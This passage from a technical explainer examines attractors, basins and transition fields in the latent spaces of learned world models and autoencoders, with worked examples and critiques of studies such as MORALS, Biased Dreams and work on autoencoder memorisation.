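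| System | MORALS, full state, 2 dimensions | V-MORALS, images, 2 dimensions | V-MORALS, images, 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Cart and pole | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Robot hand | 0.93 | not tested | not tested |
| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) | not tested | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The high scores for the humanoid and the hand are weaker evidence for MORALS than the scores for the pendulum and the cart. The humanoid and hand controllers succeeded from 80% to 90% of starts, so predicting success everywhere would already give an F-score of 0.89 to 0.95. MORALS did this for the humanoid when Vieira and colleagues gave it a third latent dimension. It put the entire usable latent space in the success basin, and the score rose to 0.94. For the pendulum and the cart, only 15% to 35% of starts succeeded, so the same prediction would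 score at most 0.52, well below their actual scores of 0.89 and 0.81.

With three latent dimensions, V-MORALS never predicted success for a start that failed on the humanoid, the pendulum or the cart, but it missed between 27% and 53% of the successful starts. Noise in the images lowered its score on the humanoid from 0.84 to 0.30.

Neither study is good evidence that a learned latent space develops two attractors on its own. Vieira and colleagues restarted every training run that produced fewer than two attractors. Aladin and colleagues trained the V-MORALS encoder to place states from successful trajectories close together and far from states of failed ones, so some of the separation comes from the labels rather than the dynamics. They also applied the latent map 12 times before drawing each arrow, because fewer steps did not give a readable graph with few attractors. The prediction scores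 are more informative than the number of attractors, although the labels may have raised the scores in V-MORALS too.

### Why the latent space has to be small

Dividing each of d coordinates into k intervals gives kᵈ cells. With k = 256, that is 256 cells in one dimension, 65,536 in two and nearly 17 million in three. With LeWorldModel's 192 coordinates, even two intervals per coordinate would give 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, cells.

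Researchers can reduce the computation in two ways, but neither can handle close to 192 dimensions. The first is to divide only the cells that are still part of a node. The software in the September 2026 paper on combinatorial-topological methods does this. However, the paper reports that computing basins on the resulting uneven grid was infeasible, so it uses 256 equal intervals per dimension for that part instead. The second is to keep only cells near the data, as MORALS does. The encoded images of the two-room environment cover a two-dimensional sheet, so relatively few cells would contain any of them, but each of those cells would have 2¹⁹² corners and 3¹⁹² − 1 neighbours.

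All of these studies therefore use latent spaces of one to three dimensions. To apply the method to a Dreamer agent or to LeWorldModel, someone would have to train a second, much smaller model of the agent's behaviour. The Morse graph would describe the small model, and connecting its attractors to the agent or the world would require a further argument.

### A condition for lifting attractors

Let T be one step of the real system, with the agent's policy included, so that T sends each real state x to one definite next state. F is now the latent map with the same policy built in. The encoder E is a semiconjugacy if encoding and then stepping always gives the same result as stepping and then encoding:

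F(E(x)) = E(T(x)) for every real state x

A set is invariant if the system's map sends it exactly onto itself. If this holds exactly, E is continuous, and every latent state is the encoding of some real state, then every invariant set of the real system becomes an invariant set of the latent one, and every latent invariant set comes from a real one. The corresponding sets can still look different. For example, if a real state moves in a circle and the encoder discards the angle, the cycle becomes a fixed point.

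A learned model will not satisfy the equation exactly. The distance between F(E(x)) and E(T(x)) is the residual at x, and a small residual can be enough to create or remove an invariant set. The lifting theorem in *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics* gets around this by working with regions instead. An attracting block N is a closed region that the map sends strictly inside itself, and its tolerance τ is how far every point of the image could move in any direction before one of them might leave N. The theorem assumes that:

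- the real and the latent state spaces are compact, which for ordinary vectors means closed and bounded;
- T, F and E are continuous;
- N is an attracting block of F;
- the largest residual over all real states that encode into N is smaller than τ.

Then the real states that encode into N form an attracting block of T. If any such states exist, the block contains an attractor of the real system.

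The proof starts with a real state x whose encoding, E(x), is in N. One latent step takes E(x) to a point in the image of N. The encoding of the real next state, E(T(x)), is less than τ away from this point, so it is still inside N.

In the one-number example, let f be the latent map and take the block [−1.5, −0.5] around the attractor at −1. The block's image reaches up to −0.594, so the tolerance is 0.094. Suppose the encoder changes nothing and the real system is f(z) + 0.09. The residual is then 0.09 everywhere, so the condition holds and the real system has an attractor in the block. If the real system is f(z) + 0.1 instead, the residual slightly exceeds the tolerance. The real map sends −0.5 to −0.494, just outside the block, and the attractor is gone, leaving only the ghost from the previous section. The latent map is f in both cases, so its Morse graph is the same and shows two attractors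 each time.

The theorem also supports inferences only from the latent space to the real system. If an encoder maps every state to a single point and F maps that point to itself, the equation holds exactly, but the theorem then guarantees only that the real system has an attractor somewhere. Two real attractors that the encoder has merged will appear as one.

### How often the condition holds

The condition is hard to check. Training reduces the average residual on the training data, but the theorem depends on the largest residual over every real state in the block, including unsampled states. The paper estimates this largest residual for 15 candidate blocks, using between 28,000 and 3.8 million sampled states per block. In 11 blocks, at least one sampled residual exceeded the estimated tolerance. In the other four, none did, but unsampled states could have larger residuals. The block closest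 to its tolerance among these four had an estimated largest residual of 0.035 and a tolerance of 0.040.

Part of the problem is that the paper used the smallest blocks the graph provides, which fit tightly around the attractors. In our example, the block [0.5, 1.5] has a tolerance of 0.094, but [0.99, 1.01] has a tolerance of only about 0.005. The paper suggests searching for larger blocks that lead to the same attractor. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because it requires a block to move inside itself in a single step. A square around a fixed point may fail this requirement even if all its states spiral slowly towards the point, because the rotation first carries the corners outside the square.

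This may explain why several results were right even though the condition failed. For a ten-dimensional population model whose long-term behaviour takes place in two of its dimensions, the two-dimensional latent graph had the right attractors and unstable cycles, although the residuals were about 1,000 times the tolerance. It missed only an unstable fixed point at the origin, where there was little training data. Another test used a 13-dimensional model of a red coral population with two known stable states and an unstable one between them. A one-dimensional latent model had nodes for all three. The encoder placed both stable states in the correct nodes, but the unstable one in a region that leads to one of the attractors.

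In a three-dimensional population model, the direct computation showed two attractors and the latent graph showed three. At the extra one, the estimated residual was 0.23 and the tolerance was less than 0.0005, so the theorem gives no reason to believe that the attractor is real. The cells were less than 0.001 wide, so the graph recorded details of the latent map far smaller than the map's errors. Doubling the width of the cells in one direction removed the extra attractor, but it also gave one of the two real attractors, a cycle of four states, the index of a cycle of two.

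The paper's largest test of basins used the Chafee–Infante equation, which describes how an alloy separates into two phases. Almost every starting state leads to one of two stable patterns. The test simulated the equation with 64 numbers, trained 15 models for each latent dimension, and predicted the final pattern for 10,000 starting states.

| Latent dimensions | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
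| 1 | 42.8% | 0.59% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 56.9% | 0.32% | 42.8% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 0.07% | 39.8% |

The attractor of the full equation, including all the unstable patterns and the paths between them, is five-dimensional, so none of these models could reproduce it faithfully. They could still predict the outcome, and a three-dimensional model's predictions were wrong about once in 850 cases. But the models made no prediction for a large share of the starts, and one of the one-dimensional models made none for 97% of them. The authors suspect that the training trajectories, at 30 steps, were too short, while about a fifth of the test starts needed more than 60 steps to settle.

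## Transition fields

Basins describe where a state ends up, but an agent that plans five steps ahead depends more on how each state moves in a single step. The displacement of a latent state z under an action a is

v(z, a) = F(z, a) − z

A transition field assigns this displacement to every latent state. We can picture it as an arrow at each point of the space, with a separate set of arrows for each action. If a policy picks action a with probability π(a|z), the field averaged over that policy is

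v_π(z) = Σ π(a|z) v(z, a)

where the sum runs over the actions. For continuous actions, an average over many sampled actions replaces the sum. Many papers write "vector field" instead, a term that also covers the field of the round-trip map, E(D(z)) − z.

### Direction, speed and divergence

For the map from the earlier sections, f(z) = 1.25z − 0.25z³, the field is

v(z) = 0.25(z − z³)

The field is positive between 0 and 1 and negative above 1, so its arrows point towards 1 from both sides. The negative side mirrors this, with arrows pointing towards −1. The speed, |v|, is zero at the three fixed points, −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1 it is highest near z = 0.58, where a state moves by 0.096 per step.

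The divergence measures whether neighbouring states spread out or bunch together. To compute it, we take each coordinate of v, find how fast it changes as we move along the same coordinate of z, and add up the results. In one dimension this is the slope of v, here 0.25(1 − 3z²). It is 0.25 at 0 and −0.5 at 1, matching the growth by a quarter and the halving found earlier. In several dimensions, the divergence approximates the fraction by which a small volume of states grows or shrinks in one step, but only if steps are short.

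A fixed point can have negative divergence and still be unstable. When the second coordinate w halves at every step, the divergence at (0, 0) is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, but the point is a saddle. The shrinking along w outweighs the growth along z in the sum, yet states still move away from the point along z.

Arrows can also point towards a state that isn't an attractor. The map −f has the field −2.25z + 0.25z³, which points towards 0 from everywhere else in the interval from −1.5 to 1.5. But the steps overshoot 0. A state at 0.2 jumps to −0.248 and then to 0.306, on its way to the cycle between 1 and −1. Arrows drawn at their true length would show the overshoot by crossing 0, but if we shorten them to keep the plot legible, 0 looks like an attractor.

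### Fields with and without a potential

Some fields have a potential, a height V(z) for which v = −∇V. Every arrow then points straight downhill, and its length equals the steepness of the slope. A continuous field in one dimension always has one. For f it is

V(z) = 0.0625z⁴ − 0.125z²

This landscape has two valleys, at −1 and 1, and a hill between them at 0. The idealised two-room agent's policy moves the dot halfway to the goal g, so its field is (g − z)/2. The potential of this field is ‖z − g‖²/4, a bowl with the goal at the bottom.

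In several dimensions, a smooth field has a potential only if ∂vᵢ/∂zⱼ = ∂vⱼ/∂zᵢ for every pair of coordinates. This condition is also sufficient if the region has no holes. The field v = (−0.1w, 0.1z), which carries states around the origin, fails the test because the two derivatives are −0.1 and 0.1. If it had a potential, a state that followed the arrows around a full circle would go downhill all the way and still return to its original height, which is impossible.

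The same argument applies to an agent that repeats a movement, such as a walking robot, as long as each transition covers a small part of the cycle. Drawing its field as a landscape of hills and valleys would leave out the motion that makes it walk. When transitions are large, even a field with a potential can produce a cycle. For example, the field of −f has a potential with a single valley at 0 inside the interval, and the state jumps from one side of the valley to the other forever.

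### Estimating a field from recorded steps

Since F is a network, we can compute v(z, a) at any point we like. But most of those points correspond to no image, and a point on a two-dimensional plot doesn't determine the other coordinates. It is therefore common to start from recorded steps. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, drew fields for Dreamer-style agents in this way:

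1. Run the trained agent or its model and record the latent states. In their main model, each recorded state combined the 200 numbers of h with the mean of the 30-number stochastic part s.
2. Project the states onto two principal components, the two perpendicular directions in which the recorded states vary most.
3. Divide the resulting plane into bins.
4. Average the one-step displacements in each bin and draw the average as an arrow.

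The result describes only the states that occurred under the policy that was running. The displacement between the encodings of two successive images shows how the environment moved the latent state, while F(z, a) − z shows how the model would have moved it, so a plot of one does not establish the other.

Bins with few steps give unreliable arrows. If a bin holds 25 independent steps and the displacements have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.02, so we can't distinguish an arrow of length 0.01 from no movement. As with basin shares, the true uncertainty is usually larger if many steps come from the same rollout.

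### Motion that looks like rest

Suppose an agent uses two actions equally often. One moves the state by +0.1 and the other moves it by −0.1. The average displacement is zero, so the state appears to be at rest on the plot, although it moves at every step. After 100 steps, it is typically about 1 away from where it started.

An averaged field can also have resting points that no single action has. Suppose one action takes z to f(z) + 0.1 and the other takes it to f(z) − 0.1. The +0.1 action alone leads every starting point in the interval to a single attractor near 1.16 (see the section on ghosts), and by symmetry the −0.1 action leads them all to one near −1.16. The average of the two fields is the field of f, which has resting points at −1, 0 and 1.

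This average can be misleading, depending on how the agent behaves. If the agent picks a random action at every step, the pushes mostly cancel and a state near 1 stays there for a long time, as the averaged field suggests. If the agent keeps taking the −0.1 action, a state at 1 passes 0 after about 70 steps and never returns, so the averaged field predicts the wrong destination.

Projection can also hide motion. If a state moves only along a direction that the plot leaves out, its arrow has zero length. Using principal components doesn't prevent this, because they depend on how widely the states are spread, not on how the states move. For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor whose wallpaper changes only between episodes. Two latent coordinates encode the wallpaper, each with a standard deviation of 10, and a third encodes the agent's position, with a standard deviation of 1. If the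 three are uncorrelated, the first two principal components keep 99.5% of the variance but leave out the agent's position, so every arrow in the plot has zero length even when the agent is moving.

To guard against these errors, a paper can report the number of steps in each bin and the spread of their displacements. One useful measure of spread is the length of the average displacement divided by the average length of the displacements. It is 1 if all the steps in a bin point in the same direction and 0 in the ±0.1 example. The paper should also report the share of variance that the projection keeps, for the displacements as well as for the states. In the corridor, the projection keeps 0% of the variance in the displacements and 99.5% of the variance in the states. Finally, the paper can plot a separate field for each action, or for each group of similar actions if the actions are continuous.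 Testing whether an untrained network would produce the same picture requires separate controls.

### Transition matrices between clusters

To avoid averaging displacements, we can group the latent states into clusters and compute Pᵢⱼ, the share of steps from cluster i that end in cluster j. In the ±0.1 example with cells 0.1 wide, half of the steps from each cell go to the left neighbour and half to the right, so there is no false resting place. The clusters have to be small enough, because with cells 1 wide and evenly spread states, 90% of steps start and end in the same cell.

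The diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ is the self-transition probability. If the next cluster depends only on the current one, a state stays in cluster i for 1/(1 − Pᵢᵢ) steps on average, or 10 steps if Pᵢᵢ = 0.9. The entropy of row i, −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂ Pᵢⱼ, measures how uncertain the next cluster is. It is 0 if the next cluster is certain and 1 bit if there are two equally likely possibilities.

Self-transition probability and entropy measure different things, because a state can leave its cluster often and still be predictable. For example, if we group the states of the map −f into a negative and a positive cluster, the state switches clusters at every step. Both self-transition probabilities are then 0, and the entropy is also 0 because the current cluster determines the next one.

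To summarise the whole matrix in one entropy, we have to choose a weight for each row. *A State-Transition Information Space for Time-Series Dynamics* (2026) weights each row by the long-run share of time the system spends in that state. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a plain average over the rows. The results can differ a lot. Suppose cluster A keeps 99% of its states at each step and sends 1% to cluster B, while B keeps half and sends half back. The system then spends 98% of its time in A. The plain average is 0.54 bits, mostly because of B, even though the system rarely visits it. The weighted average is 0.10 bits.

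The entropy of each row of P can help find places where a system lingers. *Set-Oriented Approach to the Analysis of Chaotic Itinerancy* (2026) divides the state space into a grid and studies systems that stay for a while near the remains of one former attractor, then move chaotically to another. The cells around these remains have low entropy, and the cells through which the system leaves have high entropy. The paper also uses the spectral gap, which is 1 minus the absolute value of the second-largest eigenvalue of P. A large gap means the system mixes quickly and has no regions where it lingers. Two clusters that each keep 99% of their states per step have a gap of only 0.02.

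Wang and colleagues applied transition matrices to agents that had learned Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it gently. They compared ordinary recurrent networks with networks that follow Dale's principle, under which each unit's outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Each agent had two networks of 64 units, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which infers a label for each time step and a transition matrix between labels, instead of clustering the states directly. They used five labels because the task had about five common phases, such as braking and touchdown.

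In episodes of around 500 steps, the ordinary networks' activity repeated about every four steps, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a collapse onto a small limit cycle. The constrained networks had a higher trace of P (the sum of the self-transition probabilities), switched labels less often, and had labels that better matched the phases of the task. In the actor, the constrained network also had lower entropy. A perfectly regular cycle with one label per stage would have an entropy of 0, so the ordinary actor's higher entropy must come either from irregularities in the cycle or from the way the labels divide it.

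Part of the contrast may come from the agents' behaviour. The ordinary agent tended to hover near the ground and rarely reached the touchdown phase, so its inputs changed less over an episode. At the learning rates used for this comparison, it scored −6 on average and the agent with two constrained networks scored 45, while chance was −200. A network that receives monotonous input may settle into repetitive activity. Feeding both networks the same recorded episodes and comparing the matrices could separate the two explanations.

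### Rollouts that drift towards familiar states

Errors in the rollouts that Dreamer agents train on can affect what the agents learn. One common safeguard is an ensemble, a group of networks trained to make the same prediction. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where they had less training data, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would reduce. Berger and colleagues tested whether this disagreement also indicates errors that build up over many steps.

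The experiments used two versions of the recurrent state-space model, one with a Gaussian stochastic part and the other with a categorical part. The agents learned four simulated control tasks from images: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move forward. Each task had five training runs of a million environment steps. A separate ensemble of five networks predicted the next latent state.

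Berger and colleagues collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starts for each trained agent. In some rollouts, the policy reacted to the predicted states, as it does when Dreamer trains its policy. In others, the model followed a fixed sequence of actions. In a third set, the model predicted only one step ahead, each time from a latent state that included the latest image. For each task and run, they picked the ten states with the lowest ensemble disagreement across all these rollouts as familiar starts for the main tests, and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts.

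For the field plots, Berger and colleagues used the best run on each task. In the cheetah task, the rollout from an unfamiliar start moved into the main stream of arrows, which they interpret as a region that the training data supports well. The plots for the other tasks and the categorical model looked similar. For comparison, they plotted a model that uses the body state of another simulated cheetah instead of images. Its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable. They describe the drift in the Dreamer-style models as "attractor behavior", but they call this part of the analysis qualitative and present its results as observations rather than definitive findings.

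This caution is justified because the fields average over the policy's actions, and the paper's text gives neither the spread within bins nor the share of variance that the two components keep. A rollout could join the stream on the plot and still be far from it in directions the plot doesn't show. A drift over 50 steps also doesn't establish an attractor in the strict sense, and Berger and colleagues leave a formal description of the mechanism to future work.

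The policy could also explain some of the drift. A well-trained policy should bring the cheetah back from an awkward posture to its normal stride in the real environment, so even a perfect model would show unfamiliar states moving towards familiar ones. Computing a field from the rollouts with fixed actions would help separate the model's contribution from the policy's.

The error measurements are stronger evidence. Berger and colleagues added a decoder that reads the positions of the body parts from the latent state, which had little effect on the agents' performance. They then ran the actions from each rollout in the simulator and measured how far the predicted positions were from the real ones. In rollouts without new images, this physical error grew whether the start was familiar or unfamiliar. Ensemble disagreement, however, stayed low after familiar starts. After unfamiliar starts,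 it began high but soon fell to the same level.

The one-number map shows how a model's error can grow while ensemble disagreement shrinks. Suppose the real state stays at 0.2, but the model was trained on many states near 1 and few near 0.2, and has learned f. After one step, its error is 0.048. After ten steps, it predicts 0.935 and its error is 0.735. An ensemble would disagree most at the first step, when the error is still small. By the tenth step, the networks would agree because they were all trained on many states near 1, even though the real state is still 0.2.

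Disagreement fell after unfamiliar starts, but these were the ten most extreme of tens of thousands of states, so we would expect lower values afterwards even without any attraction. The familiar starts are more informative, because this selection effect can't explain why their disagreement was low from the beginning and stayed low while the physical error grew. The decoder is unlikely to be the main cause of the growing error, since predictions that started from the latest image used the same decoder and remained accurate from familiar starts.

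Berger and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator, using all 5,000 random starts from the five runs. The predictions were accurate when the models received new images at every step. Without new images, the models systematically overestimated the reward. They suggest that the familiar regions are those where the agent performs well, because a trained agent spends most of its time there. The model would then tend to predict a return to good performance, whatever had happened to the body.

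The overestimate shows how wrong the model is about a given sequence of actions. The policy chose the actions in response to predicted states, and the simulator then carried them out without feedback. Once the real body is slightly out of step with the prediction, the remaining actions no longer suit it, and a hopper may fall over. An agent that could observe its real state would correct its course and lose less reward. The overestimate matters mainly in training, where the policy learns from the predicted rewards, but the study did not measure how much it harmed learning. Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from the way these models learn their latent states and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't remove it, but they did not test this.

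### Actions as translations

In other models, a given action moves every latent state by nearly the same amount, so its field has no fixed point. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) reports such a field in a model of a single dot on a white canvas. Each action displaces the dot, much as in the two-room environment but without the wall. The model must both predict the next latent state and infer the action from two successive latent states. The need to infer the action also prevents collapse, because two identical vectors would carry no information about it.

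The latent state had 64 coordinates, but two principal components carried nearly all the variance, so a two-dimensional plot loses very little here. Within this plane, the learned dynamics were approximately

F(z, a) ≈ z + ρ(a)

where ρ(a) is a displacement that hardly depends on z. In a five-step rollout, the predicted states stayed close to the encodings of the real images. Nothing in the training loss demands equal displacements. Ivashkov and colleagues suggest that they are simply an easy solution, because the model can then read the action off the difference between two latent states.

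The field for each action is uniform, with zero divergence and a potential that slopes evenly in one direction. If opposite displacements are equally common, averaging over actions gives a field that is zero everywhere, so the plot is blank even though the model has learned the effect of every action.

Uniform fields are also easier to learn in this environment than in most others, because the dot itself moves by the same amount wherever it is. In the two-room environment, a push to the right doesn't move a dot that touches a wall on its right, so an accurate field has to change near the walls. Translations also commute, so the order of actions makes no difference for a dot on an empty canvas, but it does for an agent that has to go through a door before it turns.

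A variant with a second dot shows that the latent state can be at rest while the environment is changing. The second dot moved at random, unaffected by the agent's actions. The number of important principal components still matched the number of dimensions that the agent controlled, so the encoder had largely discarded the second dot, which could cross the canvas while the latent state barely moved.

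### An agent's preferences drawn as a field

A plot of arrows may also show something other than latent dynamics. In *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent*, LeMaitre and Perche (2026) trained agents on a simulated physics experiment with two quantum detectors. One detector is fixed, and the agent moves the other through a 301 by 301 grid of positions in space and time, one cell at a time in any of eight directions. The reward is higher where the detectors share more information, which is close to the fixed detector and along the two diagonals that light would follow.

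The agent's latent state has 20 coordinates, and its dynamics network outputs the displacement to add to the current state, so the network is by construction a transition field. But LeMaitre and Perche plot their arrows, which they call an "expected-action field", on the grid of detector positions, not in latent space. For each position, the planner scores the eight moves, and the arrow is the average move, with better-scoring moves weighted more heavily. Since the planner looks only one step ahead, the score is the predicted immediate reward. The field therefore shows which direction the agent tends to prefer.

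LeMaitre and Perche draw all arrows at the same length and average them over five agents, so a weak preference looks the same as a strong one. Where the landscape is nearly flat, a move that raises the shared information scores about 0.07 higher than a move that lowers it. With the weighting used for the plot, this makes the better move only about 5% more likely than the worse one, so the eight moves nearly cancel and their average is short.

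The diagonals are visible in the plot, and LeMaitre and Perche recover the speed of light from the planner's scores to within 0.01%. They point out that the agent does not store the geometry in this form and that the fit relies on tools they supplied, such as a filter for ridges in the scores. The reward already contained the diagonals, which run exactly through the corners of the grid cells, and this makes a close fit easier. The result shows that the agent's predictions preserved a pattern in the reward. An appendix maps the average length of the predicted latent step at each grid position, which gives the latent transition field's speed but not its direction.

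## Attractors of repeated encoding and decoding

Repeatedly decoding and re-encoding a latent state z iterates the round-trip map R(z) = E(D(z)). *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* calls R(z) − z the latent vector field and studies it mainly in autoencoders, in which an encoder E and a decoder D learn together to reproduce their input.

We can also start the loop from an image x and compute D(E(x)). If z* is a fixed point of R, then D(z*) is a fixed point of this image map, because D(E(D(z*))) = D(z*). The Jacobians of the two maps at these points have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a fixed point that passes the eigenvalue test in one space also passes it in the other. This connects the latent field with older work on attractors in image space.

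### Why training makes the map contract

The reconstruction loss is smallest when D(E(x)) = x for every training image. This makes the training images fixed points, but they are attractors only if nearby images move closer to them.

Training with noise has this effect. A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy image and has to output the clean one. Many inputs around x then share the same target, so the output varies less than the input. Suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.1. The best estimate of the clean number is the noisy one divided by 1.1. Applying this rule repeatedly shrinks every number by about 9% per step, so they all converge to 0. This attractor is the average of the data and doesn't have to be a training example.

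Masking, where the network fills in hidden parts of an image, works in a similar way. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, acts less directly, by lowering a limit on how much the network can stretch distances. With common activation functions, this limit is the product of the most that each layer's weights can stretch them. But a network that shrinks the differences between training images also reproduces them less accurately, so weight decay competes with the reconstruction loss.

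The paper also lists the bottleneck, the small number of latent coordinates, as a cause of contraction. A bottleneck removes differences between images, but it doesn't necessarily make R contract in latent space. In one of the paper's own examples, a linear autoencoder that keeps the data's principal components has E(D(z)) = z, so its field is zero everywhere and it has no attractor, however few coordinates it has.

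### The link to density

Let q(z) be the density of the encoded data. The gradient of log q, called the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. In the example with single numbers, the denoiser's displacement is x/1.1 − x = −0.1x/1.1 and the score of the noisy data is −x/1.1, so the displacement equals the noise variance, 0.1, times the score. Earlier research established this kind of relation for denoisers, and *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* extends it to the latent space of autoencoders in general. According to its informal theorem, the field is locally proportional to the score if q is smooth and R contracts throughout an open region around the encoded data.

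The formal version in the appendix proves less, namely that the field and the score have a positive inner product. The arrows then point uphill in density, but they can be almost 90 degrees away from the steepest direction. The proof assumes that:

- log q has continuous first and second derivatives;
- R shrinks all distances by at least a factor L < 1 in a convex region that contains all its fixed points;
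- training has minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on R's Jacobian, which the paper takes to mean that the encoded data are concentrated on the fixed points.

The second assumption excludes the case that interests us most. If z₁ and z₂ are both fixed points in the region, then

‖z₁ − z₂‖ = ‖R(z₁) − R(z₂)‖ ≤ L‖z₁ − z₂‖

Since L is below 1, this is possible only if z₁ = z₂. A contraction on the whole space has exactly one fixed point. If all encoded data also lie on fixed points, every image has the same encoding. This is the collapsed model from the first section, and its q is a spike with no gradient.

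Several attractors can exist only if the contraction is local. The one-number map f from the earlier sections has a slope below 1 only where |z| is above 0.58, so it contracts around −1 and 1 but stretches distances in between. In any number of dimensions, a map with two fixed points must fail to contract somewhere on the straight line between them. A theorem about several attractors would therefore have to treat the area around each one separately, and it would not cover the borders between basins.

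The proof also has a gap within a single neighbourhood. It relies on the inference that q must be higher at R(z) than at z because R(z) is closer to the fixed points. As a counterexample, suppose q is a normal density centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The map (x, y) → (x/2, 0.3x + y/2) shrinks every distance by at least 30%. It sends (10, 1) to (5, 3.5), which is closer to the peak, but the density there is about 190 times lower. A trained autoencoder may never behave like this, but the proof doesn't rule it out. For autoencoders that aren't trained as denoisers, the link to density is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

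### Attractors as prototypes

The paper also relates attractors to reconstruction error. Let Π(z) be the attractor closest to z, and let L_D be the most that the decoder can stretch distances. The paper states that

‖x − D(E(x))‖² ≤ ‖x − D(Π(E(x)))‖² + L_D²‖E(x) − Π(E(x))‖²

The first term on the right is the prototype error, which measures how badly the decoded attractor replaces the image. The second is the coverage error, which measures how far the encoding is from any attractor. If the attractors are the training images, both terms are zero for those images, but they may be large for new ones.

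The inequality can fail as stated, because the proof squares a sum and leaves out the cross term. For example, if E(x) = −0.9x and D(z) = z, the only attractor is 0. At x = 1, the left side is 3.61 and the right side is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Doubling the right side makes the inequality hold.

Even the repaired bound only limits how large the error can be, so large terms in the bound don't imply a large error. In the two-room example, a flawed decoder drew the dot a tenth closer to the room's centre, which made the centre the only attractor. If the dot is 30 pixels from the centre, the reconstruction is wrong by 3 pixels, a squared error of 9, yet the prototype and coverage terms are 900 and 729. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct well with a single attractor, and having few attractors doesn't imply poor generalisation.

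### Training images as attractors

The clearest cases of memorisation come from networks with far more weights than they need to fit a small training set. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, trained a seven-layer network on 100 handwritten digits. When they applied the network repeatedly to new digits, the images converged almost exclusively to training examples. A 14-layer network trained on 20 digits turned arbitrary images into training examples in a single step. Wider and deeper networks recovered more of their training examples, although their greater capacity would also have let them learn maps that don't contract.

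Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a ten-layer network on 500 small photographs until the loss was below 10⁻⁸. The eigenvalue test confirmed that all 500 photographs were attractors. They then searched for other attractors by starting from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found none. The search could have missed attractors with small basins, and some of their other networks had extra attractors. In a two-dimensional example with six training points, they coloured 10,000 grid points by where each ended up, and found that the basins were not simply the sets of points closest to each training example.

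### Counting attractors in ordinary autoencoders

*Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* also covers less extreme cases, using 30 convolutional autoencoders with 2 to 512 latent coordinates, trained on digits, clothing and small photographs. It iterated R from encoded training images until convergence, decoded the attractors, and measured the cosine similarity between each decoded attractor and the closest training image. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

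With 2 to 16 coordinates, the decoded attractors resembled training images more closely and the test error was higher. The paper attributes this memorisation to a lack of freedom rather than to overfitting. In a separate test with 128 coordinates, training on fewer images also made the attractors resemble training images more closely, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

For the narrow bottlenecks, high similarity is weak evidence of memorisation. An autoencoder with two coordinates can produce only a limited range of images. A blurry, typical 3 will resemble some image in a large training set, and probably some image outside it. Comparing the attractors with held-out images would show whether the network had stored particular examples.

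The study also followed one autoencoder with 128 coordinates while it learned to reproduce digits. At each stage, the study ran R from 5,000 training images, 5,000 test images and 5,000 samples of random noise. It counted two attractors as one if their cosine similarity was above 0.99. At first, all starting points led to a single attractor. The number of attractors reached from training and test images then rose, and levelled off at about the same time as the test loss. The number reached from noise changed more slowly. The attractors reached from noise became more similar to those reached from training images.

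These counts depend on the merging rule and the stopping rule. The merging rule's cosine threshold of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees and ignores length, so two attractors in the same direction at distances 1 and 2 from the origin count as one. The stopping rule can make the count too high. As reconstruction improves, E(D(z)) may come closer to z, and states then move more slowly. If a state is at distance 1 from an attractor and R closes 0.001% of the gap per step, the first step has length 10⁻⁵. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, which the paper uses in another experiment, the state would count as converged almost where it started. Part of the rise in the counts could therefore reflect slower movement instead of new attractors.

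Finding an attractor in a trained agent is little evidence of what the agent has learned, since standard random weights can produce one on their own. In an untrained autoencoder with two coordinates, the whole field pointed towards one attractor at the origin. In the same paper, 12 types of image network with random weights all produced outputs that varied less than the random noise they were fed. Lower variance doesn't prove that every pair of points moves closer together, so the autoencoder's single attractor is more direct evidence.

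### Attractors in large pretrained models

The same study looked for attractors in the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The search started from 4,096 samples of random noise, so it needed no images. The study then encoded 500 images from each of six datasets, including satellite and medical images, and approximated each encoding as a weighted sum of a few attractors. On all six datasets, the attractors gave lower errors than the same number of random perpendicular directions.

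Random directions are an easy baseline to beat because they lack the smooth areas and edges that most images share. The decoded attractors looked like textures and geometric patterns, not objects. Comparing them with standard patterns, such as waves of different frequencies, would show whether they contain anything more specific than smooth areas and edges.

Another experiment used a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to detect unfamiliar images. The study first found the attractors of 2,000 training images, then recorded the path of each new image under repeated encoding and decoding. The image's score was the average distance from each point on its path to the nearest training attractor. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, for which guessing would give 50.

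| Score | SUN397 (scenes) | Places365 (scenes) | Textures | iNaturalist (plants and animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to attractors | 91.2 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 91.3 |
| Distance from the average encoding, scaled by spread | 58.0 | 45.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 |
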